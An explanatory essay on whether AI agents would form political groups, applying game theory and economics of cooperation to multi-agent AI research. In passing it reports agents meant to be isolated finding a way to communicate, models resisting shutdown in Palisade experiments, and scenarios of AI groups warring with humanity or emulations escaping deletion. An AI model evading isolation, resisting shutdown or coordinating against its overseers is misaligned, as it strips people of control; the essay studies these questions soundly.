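# Whether artificial intelligences would form political groups, and what that would mean for cooperation and conflict

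## What would count as a political group of artificial intelligences

People form political groups by settling on common rules, dividing up work and accepting leaders, and these groups trade, ally and fight with one another. Some argue that capable AI systems would do the same. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein describes how this might happen. AI systems could begin with small joint actions such as strikes, then pool resources for research that benefits all of them, adopt voting or some other rule for combining preferences, create a common police force, and finally collect taxes backed by the threat of force. Nobody has observed anything like the last of these steps, but the first became less hypothetical in July 2026, when roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, according to *Brief independent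 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

The idea of an AI society contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- AI agents would form organised groups.
- Those groups would have leaders and specialised roles.
- The groups would have aims opposed to one another's, or to those of human beings.

A group can be organised without a leader, and it can have a strict chain of command without being in conflict with anyone. Goldstein argues that AI systems could even fight a war against humanity without a government of their own, for instance as loosely coordinated guerrillas in a civil war. He applies the same analysis to a single very capable agent, a swarm of identical agents and a union of different ones. We could therefore infer little about whether AI agents were hostile from whether they had a leader.

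### Agents, models and instances

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing and taking actions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of how engineers build such systems, describes a loop in which the agent observes its surroundings, updates its record of the current state, chooses an action, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next one. A program that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, has stricter criteria. The system must do most tasks independently, though a person may still make the critical decisions, and it must be able to change its environment through tools, which in practice means write access to a computer. Write access matters for groups because an agent that can leave a file where another agent will find it can communicate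 with that agent, even if nobody intended it to.

An agent runs on a model, which Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe as the abstract function defined by an architecture and a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task, memory and budget, and many instances can share one model. An instance can't be identified with a machine, because one processor can serve many conversations at once, and one conversation can pass from a server in New York to others in Texas and California. Philosophers therefore tend to favour the "virtual instance", the model as it runs on a single conversation, whatever the hardware. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ties the unit to the memory of the conversation, so the unit could survive a switch from one model to another halfway through.

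A thousand instances of one model could count as one actor or as a thousand. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) discusses the film *Her*, whose AI character knows how many people she is talking to and how many of them she loves. Conversational systems designed like today's lack that integration, because an instance in one conversation has no information about the others. This counts against treating all the instances as one actor but does not settle the question, since separate instances can still serve one purpose.

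Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose counting agents by their goals. They imagine an agent that spawns seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, and ask how many agents the law should recognize. To answer, they use the example of twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Betty does wrong, Anna always gets the blame, and Betty cares nothing for Anna. Punishing Anna then deters nobody, so the law has to treat the twins as two agents. Now suppose each twin is content so long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and sign her own property over to Betty, and only a law that treats the pair as one agent can deter them.

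Two copies can be separate actors or something close to one actor, even if developers gave them the same goal word for word. Some goals are what philosophers call indexical, meaning they count as achieved only if the agent itself achieves them. For example, a climber who wants to reach a summit is not satisfied when her friend gets there. If a thousand instances each want *their own* task to succeed, they are a thousand actors with something to bargain about, but they are close to a single actor if they all want *the* task to succeed, no matter which instance does it.

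There is little evidence about which description fits current systems. Arbel and colleagues cite July 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt added that the computer held the only copy of the model and that the model would never run again. Arbel and colleagues read this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That is possible, but such a dramatic sentence might have affected the models for other reasons. They also point out that behaviour is a poor guide to goals, since two instances can act alike while pursuing different ends, or act differently while pursuing the same one. The right way to count AIs may therefore vary from case to case, and anyone making an argument about AI groups should state which way of counting they assume.

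### From similar behaviour to a political group

When it starts to rain, hundreds of people in a street open their umbrellas because they face the same weather, and none of them needs to know that the others exist. Instances of one model are especially likely to behave alike without contact, because they run on the same weights. A thousand identical answers to the same question are therefore not evidence that the instances coordinated.

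Coordination begins when each party's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. For example, drivers can coordinate on which side of the road to use without meeting.

An organised group has shared conventions, assigned roles and some way of deciding together. An amateur choir, for example, rehearses on Tuesdays, has a conductor and a treasurer, and votes on the programme. A singer who dislikes the programme stays at home, with no further consequences.

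A political group makes decisions that its members treat as binding, settles disputes between them and acts on their behalf with outsiders. A housing cooperative is a small example. The residents' meeting sets a charge that even those who voted against it must pay, a committee settles quarrels between neighbours, and the chair signs the contract with the roofers. Two political groups with conflicting aims are factions.

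Six features make it possible to place a set of AI agents on this scale:

1. Shared conventions. Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, an essay on how an order among AI agents can come to constrain the agents that produced it, separates conventions from instructions. An experimenter supplies an instruction. A convention gets its authority from uptake: an agent sees others use a marker in a certain way, adopts it, and so makes it firmer.
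2. Differentiated roles. Agents keep to different kinds of work and depend on one another's results. One of them may be a coordinator, which assigns work or settles who does what. A coordinator is a leader only if the others follow its directions because of its position, and if it can speak for the group.
3. Decisions treated as binding. The telling case is an agent that complies when its own task would go better if it did not. Agents often write out their reasoning, and a line about obeying the group is useful evidence, but Grinbaum cautions that such text may not report what actually caused the behaviour. Compliance at a cost is harder to explain away.
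4. Enforcement. Something happens to a member that breaks a rule: it loses access to a shared resource, or the others stop answering it.
5. Persistence when members leave. Many instances run only until their task ends or their budget runs out. If the rules and projects disappear with the agent that started them, there was a collaboration and no institution.
6. Aims of the group's own. The group pursues something that nobody assigned to any member, and this aim explains choices that the members' separate tasks do not.

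Of these features, binding decisions and enforcement matter most, because they make a group political. An organised group can have conventions and roles, and can outlast its founders, while remaining as voluntary as the choir. Grinbaum adds three marks of a full corporate agent: a stable membership, a unified procedure for reaching decisions, and a mechanism through which others can hold the whole group responsible. A loose collective may lack these even when its members defer to it. Their absence matters most to outsiders, because a promise is of little use if nobody can tell who made it or whom it binds.

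### Two problems that a group has to solve

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes between two difficulties that people usually describe as "getting people to cooperate".

In a coordination game, the parties gain by making matching choices. Suppose two agents edit the same files and need a way to show that a file is in use. They could either mark the file's name or add an entry to a shared list. In each cell below, the first number is agent A's gain and the second is agent B's.

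| | B marks the name | B writes in the list |
|---|---|---|
| A marks the name | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A writes in the list | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria: neither agent can do better by changing its choice alone. Once they have settled on a sign, nobody has to enforce the choice. The difficulty is settling on the same sign, though precedent, an announcement or some obvious feature of one option can be enough. This becomes harder if the agents want different signs. If matching on one sign pays them 3 and 1, and matching on the other pays them 1 and 3, instead of 2 each, both still prefer any agreement to none, but each wants the other to give way. A coordinator whose word they both accept would then help both.

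Sharing an aim does not remove this problem. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training groups of agents, describes a project in which sixteen agents worked in parallel from a task list with locks. Adding agents stopped helping when they worked on the same large bug and got in each other's way.

In a collective action problem, all gain if all contribute, but each gains more by leaving the work to others. Goldstein's example of AI systems pooling resources for research would be one if every system could use the results whether or not it had contributed. For example, five agents could each spend 2 units of budget on a shared tool, and each contribution would be worth 1 unit to all five, including the contributor. The table shows one agent's net gain, depending on how many of the other four contribute.

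| Others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent contributes | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The agent does not | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The payoff in the lower row is always 1 higher, so an agent that cares only about its own budget never contributes. If all five agents reason this way, each ends with 0, when each could have had 3. In general, if there are *n* agents and each contribution takes *c* from the contributor and gives *b* to every member, the problem arises whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*.

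Talking can solve the file problem but not this one, because an agent that has promised to contribute still gains by breaking its promise. A penalty for defaulting solves it if the penalty exceeds *c* − *b*, which is 1 here. But somebody has to watch for defaulters and impose the penalty, and if that work is a burden to whoever does it, it is a shared good of the same kind. Enforcement is therefore especially important among the six features, because a group that has it has found some way to overcome the temptation to free-ride.

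An agent that values a gain to any of the five as much as its own will contribute without any penalty, because it gives up 2 and the group gains 5. A thousand instances with a single non-indexical goal would have no collective action problem, and so no need of taxes or police to solve one, though they would still have to agree on matters such as who edits which file.

### Designed and unprompted organisation

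Developers already build groups of AI agents with managers and departments. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, define an AI Organization as a system whose agents take on different roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal. Their simulated consultancy has managers who oversee work, specialists who analyse one area and interns who search the web, and a prompt gives each agent its role. *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025) simulates a state with 17 agents: ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. The researchers wrote traumatic life stories for many of them. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) traces the approach to older work on "electronic institutions", where the system's rules set out roles, protocols, monitoring and enforcement.

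Several of these groups would score well on the six features, but their scores are almost no evidence that AI agents would form groups on their own. A model instructed to act as prime minister has shown that it can play the part, not that agents without instructions would create the office. Designed groups do establish what agents are able to do, and they are good for studying what happens once an organisation exists.

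It is not always clear whether agents have organised themselves or been organised by their designers. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) introduces a statistical test of whether a set of agents is a mere collection or an integrated collective. Giving each agent a persona made the agents differ in stable ways. When they were also instructed to think about what the other agents might do, their contributions complemented one another towards the goal. One line of a prompt can therefore produce much of what an observer might take for spontaneous organisation. *Avalon-M1* is a case in between. Its designers provide the means of communication and start each organisation with a chief executive that hires, but they do not write the division of labour. The agents learn roles and delegation through training that rewards the group's collective result.

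Unplanned behavior can also appear inside a planned structure. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, when some agents refused to work on a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and passed their contributions among themselves. The prompts set the agents' roles, but the agents chose whom to write to at each turn, and those choices had the effect of excluding the objectors.

The strongest evidence that agents would organise of their own accord would come from agents that had no instruction to cooperate, no assigned roles and no channel provided for the purpose. Even these agents would have social forms to draw on, because language models, as Grinbaum points out, have learned them from human writing along with words such as "team", "owner" and "veto". Whether the agents are only imitating us matters little for prediction, since the agents that companies deploy will have learned from the same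 kind of writing.

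## The argument that rational agents form groups with leaders and specialised roles

The prediction that AI agents would form groups draws on an older argument about people, which economists and political theorists developed over several centuries. They call an agent rational if it chooses whatever best serves its goals, selfish or generous, given what it expects others to do. The argument begins with the gains from dividing up work, then turns to the difficulty of coordinating specialists, the temptation to free-ride, and finally the need for protection. Each stage adds a premise about the agents or their circumstances that may not hold even if the agents are rational.

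### Specialisation pays

Suppose agent A can do 6 analyses or 3 builds in an hour, agent B can do 2 analyses or 2 builds, and a job needs one of each. Alone, A takes half an hour per job and B takes an hour. A is faster at both tasks, but B is still useful to it. A gives up two analyses for each build, while B gives up only one, so it makes sense for B to build.

| Arrangement | A's hour | B's hour | Jobs finished |
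|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 2 analyses, 2 builds | 1 analysis, 1 build | 3 |
| B only builds | 3.33 analyses, 1.33 builds | 2 builds | 3.33 |
| B only analyses | 0.67 analyses, 2.67 builds | 2 analyses | 2.67 |

The pair gains a third of a job an hour without either agent working faster. If each takes the wrong role, they finish fewer jobs than they would have alone, so they need a way to find out which agent is relatively better at each task.

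This assumes that the agents differ in the ratio of their abilities, which identical copies would not. It also assumes that handing work over uses up less than the third of a job that they gain. Even then, they still have to bargain over how to divide the gain. Alone, A can get 2 jobs an hour and B can get 1. Any division of the extra third leaves both at least as well off as before, and the example gives no reason to prefer one division over another.

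Agents that start out identical can still gain from specialising if practice makes them better at a task. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994) describes a product that requires a range of tasks. In a team of *n* workers, each takes on 1/*n* of the range. Each member can then spend *n* times as long on each task as a worker who does everything, and can use some of that time for learning. Output per member is proportional to *n*^θ, where θ is larger the more that learning raises productivity. If nothing offset this gain, everyone in the market would join a single team.

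Coordination costs limit the size of teams. Members of a large team each receive a small share of what they produce, so they have more reason to shirk. A specialist whom the others can't replace can hold out for a better deal. Messages can also be lost or misleading. Becker and Murphy combine these problems into a cost per member, *C*(*n*), which rises with the size of the team, *n*. If *B*(*n*) is output per member, the best team size maximises *B*(*n*) − *C*(*n*). At that size, adding a member would raise the cost per member by as much as it raised output per member.

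If, to use invented figures, *B*(*n*) is the square root of *n* and *C*(*n*) is *n*/10, the best team has 25 members, each of whom nets 2.5. At 100 members, the cost equals the entire output. If the cost of coordination halves, so that *C*(*n*) is *n*/20, the best team has 100 members and each nets 5. A modest change in the cost of coordination can therefore greatly change the size of groups.

Pediatrics illustrates the limit to specialisation. A pediatrician who saw only one disease would know more about it, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several such specialists. Most pediatricians therefore treat a wide range of illnesses, but Becker and Murphy point out that some specialise in liver disease or cancer, which take extensive knowledge to detect and treat.

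The model has little to do with politics. A "team" in Becker and Murphy's sense may be a single firm or a string of firms that trade with one another, and its members may have conflicting interests. They also assume that competition drives teams to the most productive size. That is reasonable for car makers and their suppliers, but agents without markets or contracts might never find the arrangement that suits them best.

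### Coordination is costly

Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that firms, in which managers tell people what to do, exist because using a market has costs. Many economists of the 1930s thought that prices coordinated the economy, and Coase quoted Arthur Salter's description of an economy that "works itself" under no central control. If prices were enough, it would be hard to explain why anybody set up a firm. Dourado, in an essay with the same title, says the costs of using a market include discovering the relevant prices and negotiating contracts that plan for every contingency. An entrepreneur who starts a firm is betting that she can direct the work for less. But direction also has costs, which tend to rise as the firm grows, and this is the usual explanation for why the whole economy isn't one firm.

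One reason to have a coordinator is that it reduces the number of links a group needs. If each of 1,200 agents keeps in touch with every other, the group needs 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 links. If one agent coordinates and the rest deal only with it, the group needs 1,199.

The coordinator then has to handle all 1,199 links itself. With a middle layer, one agent at the top could deal with 34 others, each of which looks after 34 or 35 more. There are still 1,199 links in total, and no agent has more than 36. But a message between two agents at the bottom may now pass through three intermediaries, any of which can delay or garble it.

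A central point of contact reduces the number of links, but it doesn't have to be an agent. If all 1,200 agents read and write on one notice board, they need only 1,200 links and nobody is in charge. Similarly, Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices let people use knowledge that no single person has. We can't infer from the burden of communication alone that a group would have a coordinator, still less a leader.

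Expertise is a better reason for layers. In a theory that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000, workers at the bottom learn to solve common problems and pass rare ones up to someone who has learned to solve them. Suppose ten workers each meet an unusual problem once a day, and learning to solve such problems takes a month. If one of them learns and answers the others' questions, the other nine don't need to spend that month learning. This depends on knowledge being hard to acquire and questions being easy to ask.

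Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, applied this theory to American lawyers, using data on their earnings and on how their offices were organised. By fitting a model to the data, they estimate that working in such hierarchies raises output by at least 30%. They did not observe firms reorganising, so the figure depends on the model being roughly right. It also concerns hierarchies of knowledge, in which senior colleagues answer the hard questions. Those colleagues may also hand out assignments and dismiss people, but the theory doesn't require the same person to do both.

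### Shared projects invite free riding

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it together, even if they are all rational and agree on the aim and the method. Until the 1960s many social scientists had assumed that they would, despite the temptation to leave the work to others.

Olson distinguished three kinds of group. Imagine a tool that costs 10 to make and is worth 100 in total, divided equally among the members:

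- In a group of 5, the tool is worth 20 to each, so any one of them would gain by paying for it alone. Olson called such a group "privileged". It will probably get its tool without any organisation.
- In a group of 20, it is worth 5 to each. Nobody would pay alone, but three could split the cost and all come out ahead, and the members are few enough to notice who is holding back. Olson called this an "intermediate" group and thought that the result could go either way.
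- In a group of 1,000, it is worth 0.1 to each. At least 101 members would have to share the cost before any contributor gained, and no one would notice one contribution more or less. This is a "latent" group, which will act only if something rewards contributors individually or punishes those who hold back.

Olson called such rewards and punishments "selective incentives". He concluded that most labour unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership.

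A friendly critic suggested that a large organisation could ask its members for pledges and go ahead only if nearly all signed. Olson replied that a member who expected the others to sign would still do better by not signing. If the scheme required every signature, each member could demand a bribe for signing.

Olson did allow for a case in which a large group gets what it wants without incentives. If one member values a good enough to pay for all of it, and the cost does not rise when others use it, millions could benefit from that member's work. He thought this case had no practical importance, partly because the lone provider would supply far too little. Software makes it less unusual, since an agent that writes a program for its own use can let a thousand others run it at almost no cost. A group can therefore get some benefits without having to police contributions to a shared project.

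Members may also free-ride on the work of administering selective incentives. In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed solving this by having one member monitor the others and keep whatever is left after they have been paid. A monitor who overlooks shirking then loses money.

*A theory of leadership in human cooperative groups* (Hooper, Kaplan and Boone, 2010) applies similar reasoning to groups outside modern firms. In its model, a member who contributes gives up 1 unit of payoff to produce 2, which the whole group shares equally, so in any group of more than two a contributor gets back less than it put in. After each round there is a 90% chance of another. A member who watches one other member loses 0.05 units a round. Punishing a defaulter takes 0.15 units from the punisher and 1.5 from the defaulter, who contributes after being punished once.

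Suppose nobody contributes at first, and one member decides to watch and punish all the rest. With these figures, the formula of Hooper and colleagues implies that this member gains overall in groups of up to 13 and loses in larger ones. If watching and punishing take twice as many resources, the limit falls to 7. A second kind of free-riding comes from members who contribute but never police anyone. They benefit from enforcement without doing any of it, so monitoring tends to decline.

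Instead of all watching one another, members can have a leader who watches everyone in return for a share of the output. In a group of 1,200, mutual monitoring takes 1,438,800 checks each round, whereas a separate leader needs only 1,200. But Hooper and colleagues get much the same result when they remove this advantage. More importantly, an ordinary member gains less from catching a defaulter as the group grows, while the leader's gain does not shrink, because the leader taxes every contribution.

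The size of this tax depends partly on how many candidates there are and how difficult a leader is to remove. When everyone contributes and pays willingly, the leader covers its costs at a tax of 2.5%, and members do better than they would without cooperation at any rate below 50%. In the model, members choose the candidate who asks for the lowest tax. If there are plenty of candidates, they undercut one another until the leader and members do equally well, which happens at a rate of about 5% in a group of 20. If candidates are scarce or a leader is difficult to remove, the rate can climb towards 50%, leaving members barely better off than without cooperation.

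Some evidence from human societies suggests that people accept leaders when a task needs one. In Lamalera, Indonesia, crews of eight to twelve hunt sperm whales under a boat manager, who also deals with the craftsmen and others entitled to a share. The same community has no such role for fishing with nets or hooks. Leadership is also common in war, which requires many people and gives each a strong reason to hang back. Among the foraging societies in a standard cross-cultural sample, 74% have informal leaders in war and 7% have formal ones. Among societies that live by horticulture and shifting cultivation, the figures are 35% and 55%.

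These cases do not show why people follow leaders. Garfield (2025) relates whether someone becomes a leader to how others perceive that person's ability to provide benefits or impose costs. People may therefore accept a leader because they find her useful or because they fear her.

### Protection favours binding authority

The argument so far concerns production, but agents can also take things from one another or harm one another. In *Leviathan* (1651) Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a common power over them would live in a state of war, even if most of them wanted only a quiet life. Others can kill even the strongest person, and nobody can be sure that a neighbour won't attack, so everyone has a reason to attack first. Promises do not help much if nobody punishes those who break them. Hobbes concluded that everyone should submit to a sovereign with the power to punish, provided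 that the others submit too.

The premises are that the agents can seriously harm each other, cannot protect themselves well enough alone, and have no other reason to trust promises. They would not need a sovereign if they could all move out of each other's reach, or if attacks always failed.

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), tried to show how such an authority could arise without anybody planning it. People first form associations in which every member answers any other member's call for help. This is tiresome, since everyone is always on call and one quarrelsome member can keep the rest busy. Some people therefore specialise in protection and set up agencies to sell it, which is another example of the division of labour. Eventually, clients of two different agencies have a dispute, and the agencies disagree about who is right.

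Nozick considered three possibilities. If one agency usually wins the fights, the other's clients will leave. If each wins near its own base, people will move or change agencies until each has a territory. If they are evenly matched, they will tire of fighting and agree to accept a third party's rulings. In every case, nearly everyone in a given area ends up under one system for settling disputes.

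This explains why protection might concentrate when other services do not: a second-best protector is worth little against clients of the best one, while a second-best baker still sells good bread. It is less clear that agencies that accept the same arbitrator have become one authority. They might remain separate firms with a standing agreement, as companies from different countries do when they use the same arbitration court. Nozick's story also depends partly on territory, and it is uncertain what would correspond to territory for agents with no fixed location.

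### Where conflict of interest comes in

Agents that all want the same result, no matter which of them brings it about, have no collective action problem. They would still gain from specialising if they had different strengths or could learn from practice. If they disagreed about the facts, they might adopt a rule for deciding, and one of them might make the final decision. But they would not need to punish shirkers or protect themselves from one another. Specialisation and the difficulty of coordinating can therefore lead agents to form an organised group, perhaps a large one with several layers, without politics.

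Free-riding and the need for protection arise only when interests conflict, though the conflict need not be deep. Olson's workers all want higher wages, but each would also like to avoid paying union dues. The conflict may also be between the group and outsiders. Agents that shared a single aim and faced a common enemy could need a commander to direct the defence, but they would not need to conscript anyone.

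Becker and Murphy make the related point that affection within families reduces shirking and squabbling over shares, which makes an extensive division of labour easier. Shared aims may therefore lead to more specialisation and less government.

Irrigation provides a partial test, because it involves both heavy work and frequent quarrels. The historian Karl Wittfogel argued in 1957 that organising mass labour on canals and dykes required strong central management, which then became the despotic state. According to Hooper and colleagues, the anthropologist Timothy Earle reviewed the evidence in 1978 and found that very large systems could grow piece by piece, with individual households maintaining them. Only defence in war, the allocation of water rights and the settlement of disputes seemed to require a powerful centre.

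### Cooperation without rulers

Even where interests conflict, cooperation may hold without a ruler, partly because agents often meet again. The political theorist Michael Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, observes that Hobbes in effect analysed a single encounter. David Hume, writing a century later, took account of how people discount future benefits and recognised that group size matters.

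None of the five agents with the shared tool would contribute if they made the choice only once, but they can do better if they face it repeatedly. Suppose each contributes only as long as everyone has done so before. An agent that contributes gets 3 in every round. One that does not contribute gets 4 once and nothing after that. If *w* is the probability of another round, contributing is worth 3/(1 − *w*) on average, which is at least 4 whenever *w* is 1/4 or more. Fairly short-lived agents could therefore cooperate without anyone to enforce it.

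In theory this works for larger groups too, but it is fragile. If each agent accidentally fails to contribute in one round out of a thousand, five agents get through 99.5% of rounds without a lapse, while 1,200 agents get through only 30%. In the larger group, the threat to stop contributing would usually end cooperation within two rounds. More forgiving strategies survive accidents better, but they also make deliberate shirking easier. Cooperation is much easier for two agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* explains that if they can agree either to act together or not to act, neither can free-ride unless the other is willing to be generous.

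A second reason comes from the study of how people manage shared pastures, fisheries and water. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recalls that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", because it implied that no self-interested person would contribute to a public good except in small groups or under coercion. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described communities that had done much better than the thesis predicted. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a farmer could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter, and the official who enforced the rule kept half of the fines. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey drew lots for fishing sites and moved one site along each day, so anyone who took the wrong site soon met the person whose turn it was.

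These communities did not need an outside ruler to cooperate, but they did have rules, monitoring and penalties. Törbel paid its monitor much as Alchian and Demsetz recommended. By the definition used here, a village that binds its members to such rules and settles their disputes is a political group, though it has hardly any hierarchy. Ostrom's cases therefore count against the claim that cooperation requires a ruler, but they do not show that it can work without enforcement.

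The usual reply is that such arrangements work only on a small scale, where people know one another. The model of Hooper and colleagues partly supports this, since mutual monitoring breaks down as groups grow, while leadership continues to work. But Ostrom's communities ranged from about 50 people to 15,000, and the larger ones were often made up of smaller groups. At the model's lower monitoring burden, 1,200 agents could form 100 groups of 12, each small enough for members to police one another. That would take 13,200 checks a round instead of more than a million. The groups would still have to deal with one another, but they can do this through delegates. Scale is therefore a good reason to organise agents in layers, but less of a reason to put a single leader over them all.

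Hooper and colleagues mention other ways large groups might sustain cooperation. People might refuse to help a known shirker with something else, which requires no sacrifice from the punisher. Or a leader might leave the policing to ordinary members and only make sure that they do it. The easier it is to see what others are doing, the weaker the case for a specialised enforcer, and this could be much easier or harder for AI agents than for villagers.

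### Size, number and form

Rationality alone does not determine how many groups will form, how large they will be or how they will govern themselves. With the invented coordination costs above, a thousand rational agents do best in 40 teams of 25. If those costs are halved, 10 teams of 100 are best. These teams could be firms that trade, villages with common rules, or branches of one organisation. They may not last if members keep leaving for better offers.

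We also cannot assume that a hierarchy exists because it benefits its members. Anthropologists have a rival explanation, in which hierarchy arises when some individuals have an advantage over the rest and can monopolise what the others need, and the others have nowhere better to go. Hooper and colleagues acknowledge that the two explanations are hard to separate, because the same conditions often favour both. Good land concentrated in a few places is worth defending together, but it also lets whoever holds it exploit everyone else. A despot may even provide useful services, since productive subjects pay more tribute.

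Predicting that AI agents will form a few large groups with powerful leaders requires more premises than the general argument supplies. The agents' interests would have to conflict enough to require enforcement, monitoring would have to be too demanding for the members to do themselves, and leaving or replacing a leader would have to be difficult. Equally rational agents that could easily monitor one another and leave whenever they liked might form many small groups with weak leaders, or coordinate through a notice board instead.

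## Where artificial agents differ from the agents in the argument

The argument for groups and leaders is based on human beings, who have different talents, care most about themselves and a few others, and live for decades. None of this has to be true of AI agents. Copies of one model have no differences in talent to exploit and possibly nothing to quarrel over, and many agents stop running before an institution could benefit them.

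### Specialisation among copies

In the earlier example, A and B gained from dividing up their work because B gave up fewer analyses for each build than A did. If we replace B with a copy of A, the gain disappears. Two agents that can each do 6 analyses or 3 builds an hour finish 4 jobs an hour in total if each works alone. If one of them only builds, the other does 1 build and 4 analyses, and they still finish 4 jobs.

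Copies can still gain from specialising if each kind of task takes preparation. Suppose an agent has a budget of 60 minutes and has to spend 12 minutes reading files before it can start on a new kind of task. A copy that does both kinds has 36 minutes left for work, while a copy that does only one has 48. The benefit depends heavily on the budget:

| Budget | Working time, both kinds | Working time, one kind | Gain from specialising |
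|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 6 | 18 | 200% |
| 60 minutes | 36 | 48 | 33% |
| 600 minutes | 576 | 588 | 2% |

So agents with little time have the most to gain, provided that handing work over takes each of them less than the 12 minutes it saves. But an operator could also save that time in a way no human employer can, by letting one instance do all the reading and then copying it with everything it has read. Every copy would then be ready for both kinds of task.

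Copies can also depend on one another because they have different tools and permissions. If only one instance can write to the customer database, the others need its help to change a record, however skilled they are with databases.

Developers already rely on differences between agents that share a model. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, agents in teams built from one model differ mainly in their role prompts and how their tasks are framed. In *Avalon-M1*, a chief executive and up to eight specialists run on the same weights, and the chief executive decides which tools each specialist gets. During training on software projects, the share of hires who were team leads rose from about 1% to 11%. Identical weights therefore don't prevent a hierarchy, although the designers had put the chief executive at the top from the start.

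The benefits were modest. A full team beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by an average of 3.6 percentage points across all 16. A single agent allowed to write as much text as the whole team got about four fifths of that improvement. The team's main advantage was speed, since it reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time. Two models without this training did worse in teams than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. Copies may therefore have reason to work in parallel, but they don't automatically do it well.

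It is less clear whether copies would specialise without being assigned roles. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), which proposes populations of small models with the same weights but different memories, leaves open whether different experience is enough. A simulation in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) suggests that it might be, because a stable division of labour emerged even among agents with equal skills.

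### Who does what?

Copies also tend to choose the same task, which is a problem when they need to divide work. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two instances of one model collect eight coloured balls. The instances chose at the same moment, without exchanging messages, and each got a ball only if the other had chosen a different one. With the randomness in the model's output turned off, the pair never finished within the ten steps allowed. Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help. Both chose the same obvious ball, collided, switched in the same way and collided again.

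Randomness helps two copies of an agent choose different balls, but not reliably. If both draw from the same probabilities over *K* balls, they choose different ones with a probability of at most 1 − 1/*K*. That is 7/8 with eight balls left and 1/2 with two, so they have at most a 27% chance of collecting all eight without a collision. Predicting the other agent's choice is also difficult, because an agent that imagines what its copy will do mostly repeats its own reasoning. When the agents had to split the balls between them, these predictions were right only about 30% of the time.

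In the successful method, each agent inferred from the scene whether the targets had to be divided up or tackled together, then used its label to pick its share. Agents that reason alike tend to arrive at the same division. Across the full benchmark, this method succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, compared with 71.1% for agents that tried to predict each other. Copies can therefore divide work without a leader or communication, but they need something to distinguish them from each other.

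Other experiments also suggest that giving an agent a professional title helps little unless it changes what the agent does. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) found that professional labels gave GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, no advantage over having no role, and that instructions helped only when they supplied a procedure. Different roles appeared to help in *AgentGroupChat-V2* (2025), but those roles divided up the discussion, which a title alone does not do. Going from two agents to five raised accuracy from 32.5% to 53.5% when the agents had different roles, and lowered it from 34.5% to 31.5% when all of them were the same kind of mathematical expert.

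*Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) compared groups of agents with and without roles. Every agent gave its own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds when the agents had roles, and in at least 85% when they did not. Part of this difference may have come from the wording of the prompt without roles, which also asked every agent for its best answer. Roles made the agents specialise but did not improve the group's first answer.

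### Copies with a common purpose

Copies of an AI can have conflicting interests if their goals are indexical, meaning defined relative to the copy that holds them. For example, two instances of one model would have conflicting interests if one negotiated a price for the buyer and the other for the seller.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered what would happen if copies did share their aims. The copies he had in mind were emulations, hypothetical programs that reproduce the workings of a particular human brain. He called a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

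He expected such sacrifices to be routine. The group could save an emulation at its most alert, then make a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. An emulation that cared about its own survival would rather escape than be deleted. Deletion would also keep the group's values stable. The group could test a saved emulation's loyalty thoroughly, make many copies of it and replace each copy before experience changed its values. The copies could then solve collective action problems without a law to compel them.

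Shulman thought competition would favour superorganisms. If emulations were cheap to copy, their wages would fall until they barely covered the rent of a computer, and even a small advantage in productivity would let a superorganism outbid everyone else. A superorganism would also be a dangerous opponent. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would destroy 90% of the attackers. Emulations that cared about themselves would each face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism could treat the loss as a large batch of ordinary deletions. But two superorganisms that distrusted each other could staff joint inspection teams with copies from both sides and reset the inspectors regularly so that they did not carry secrets home.

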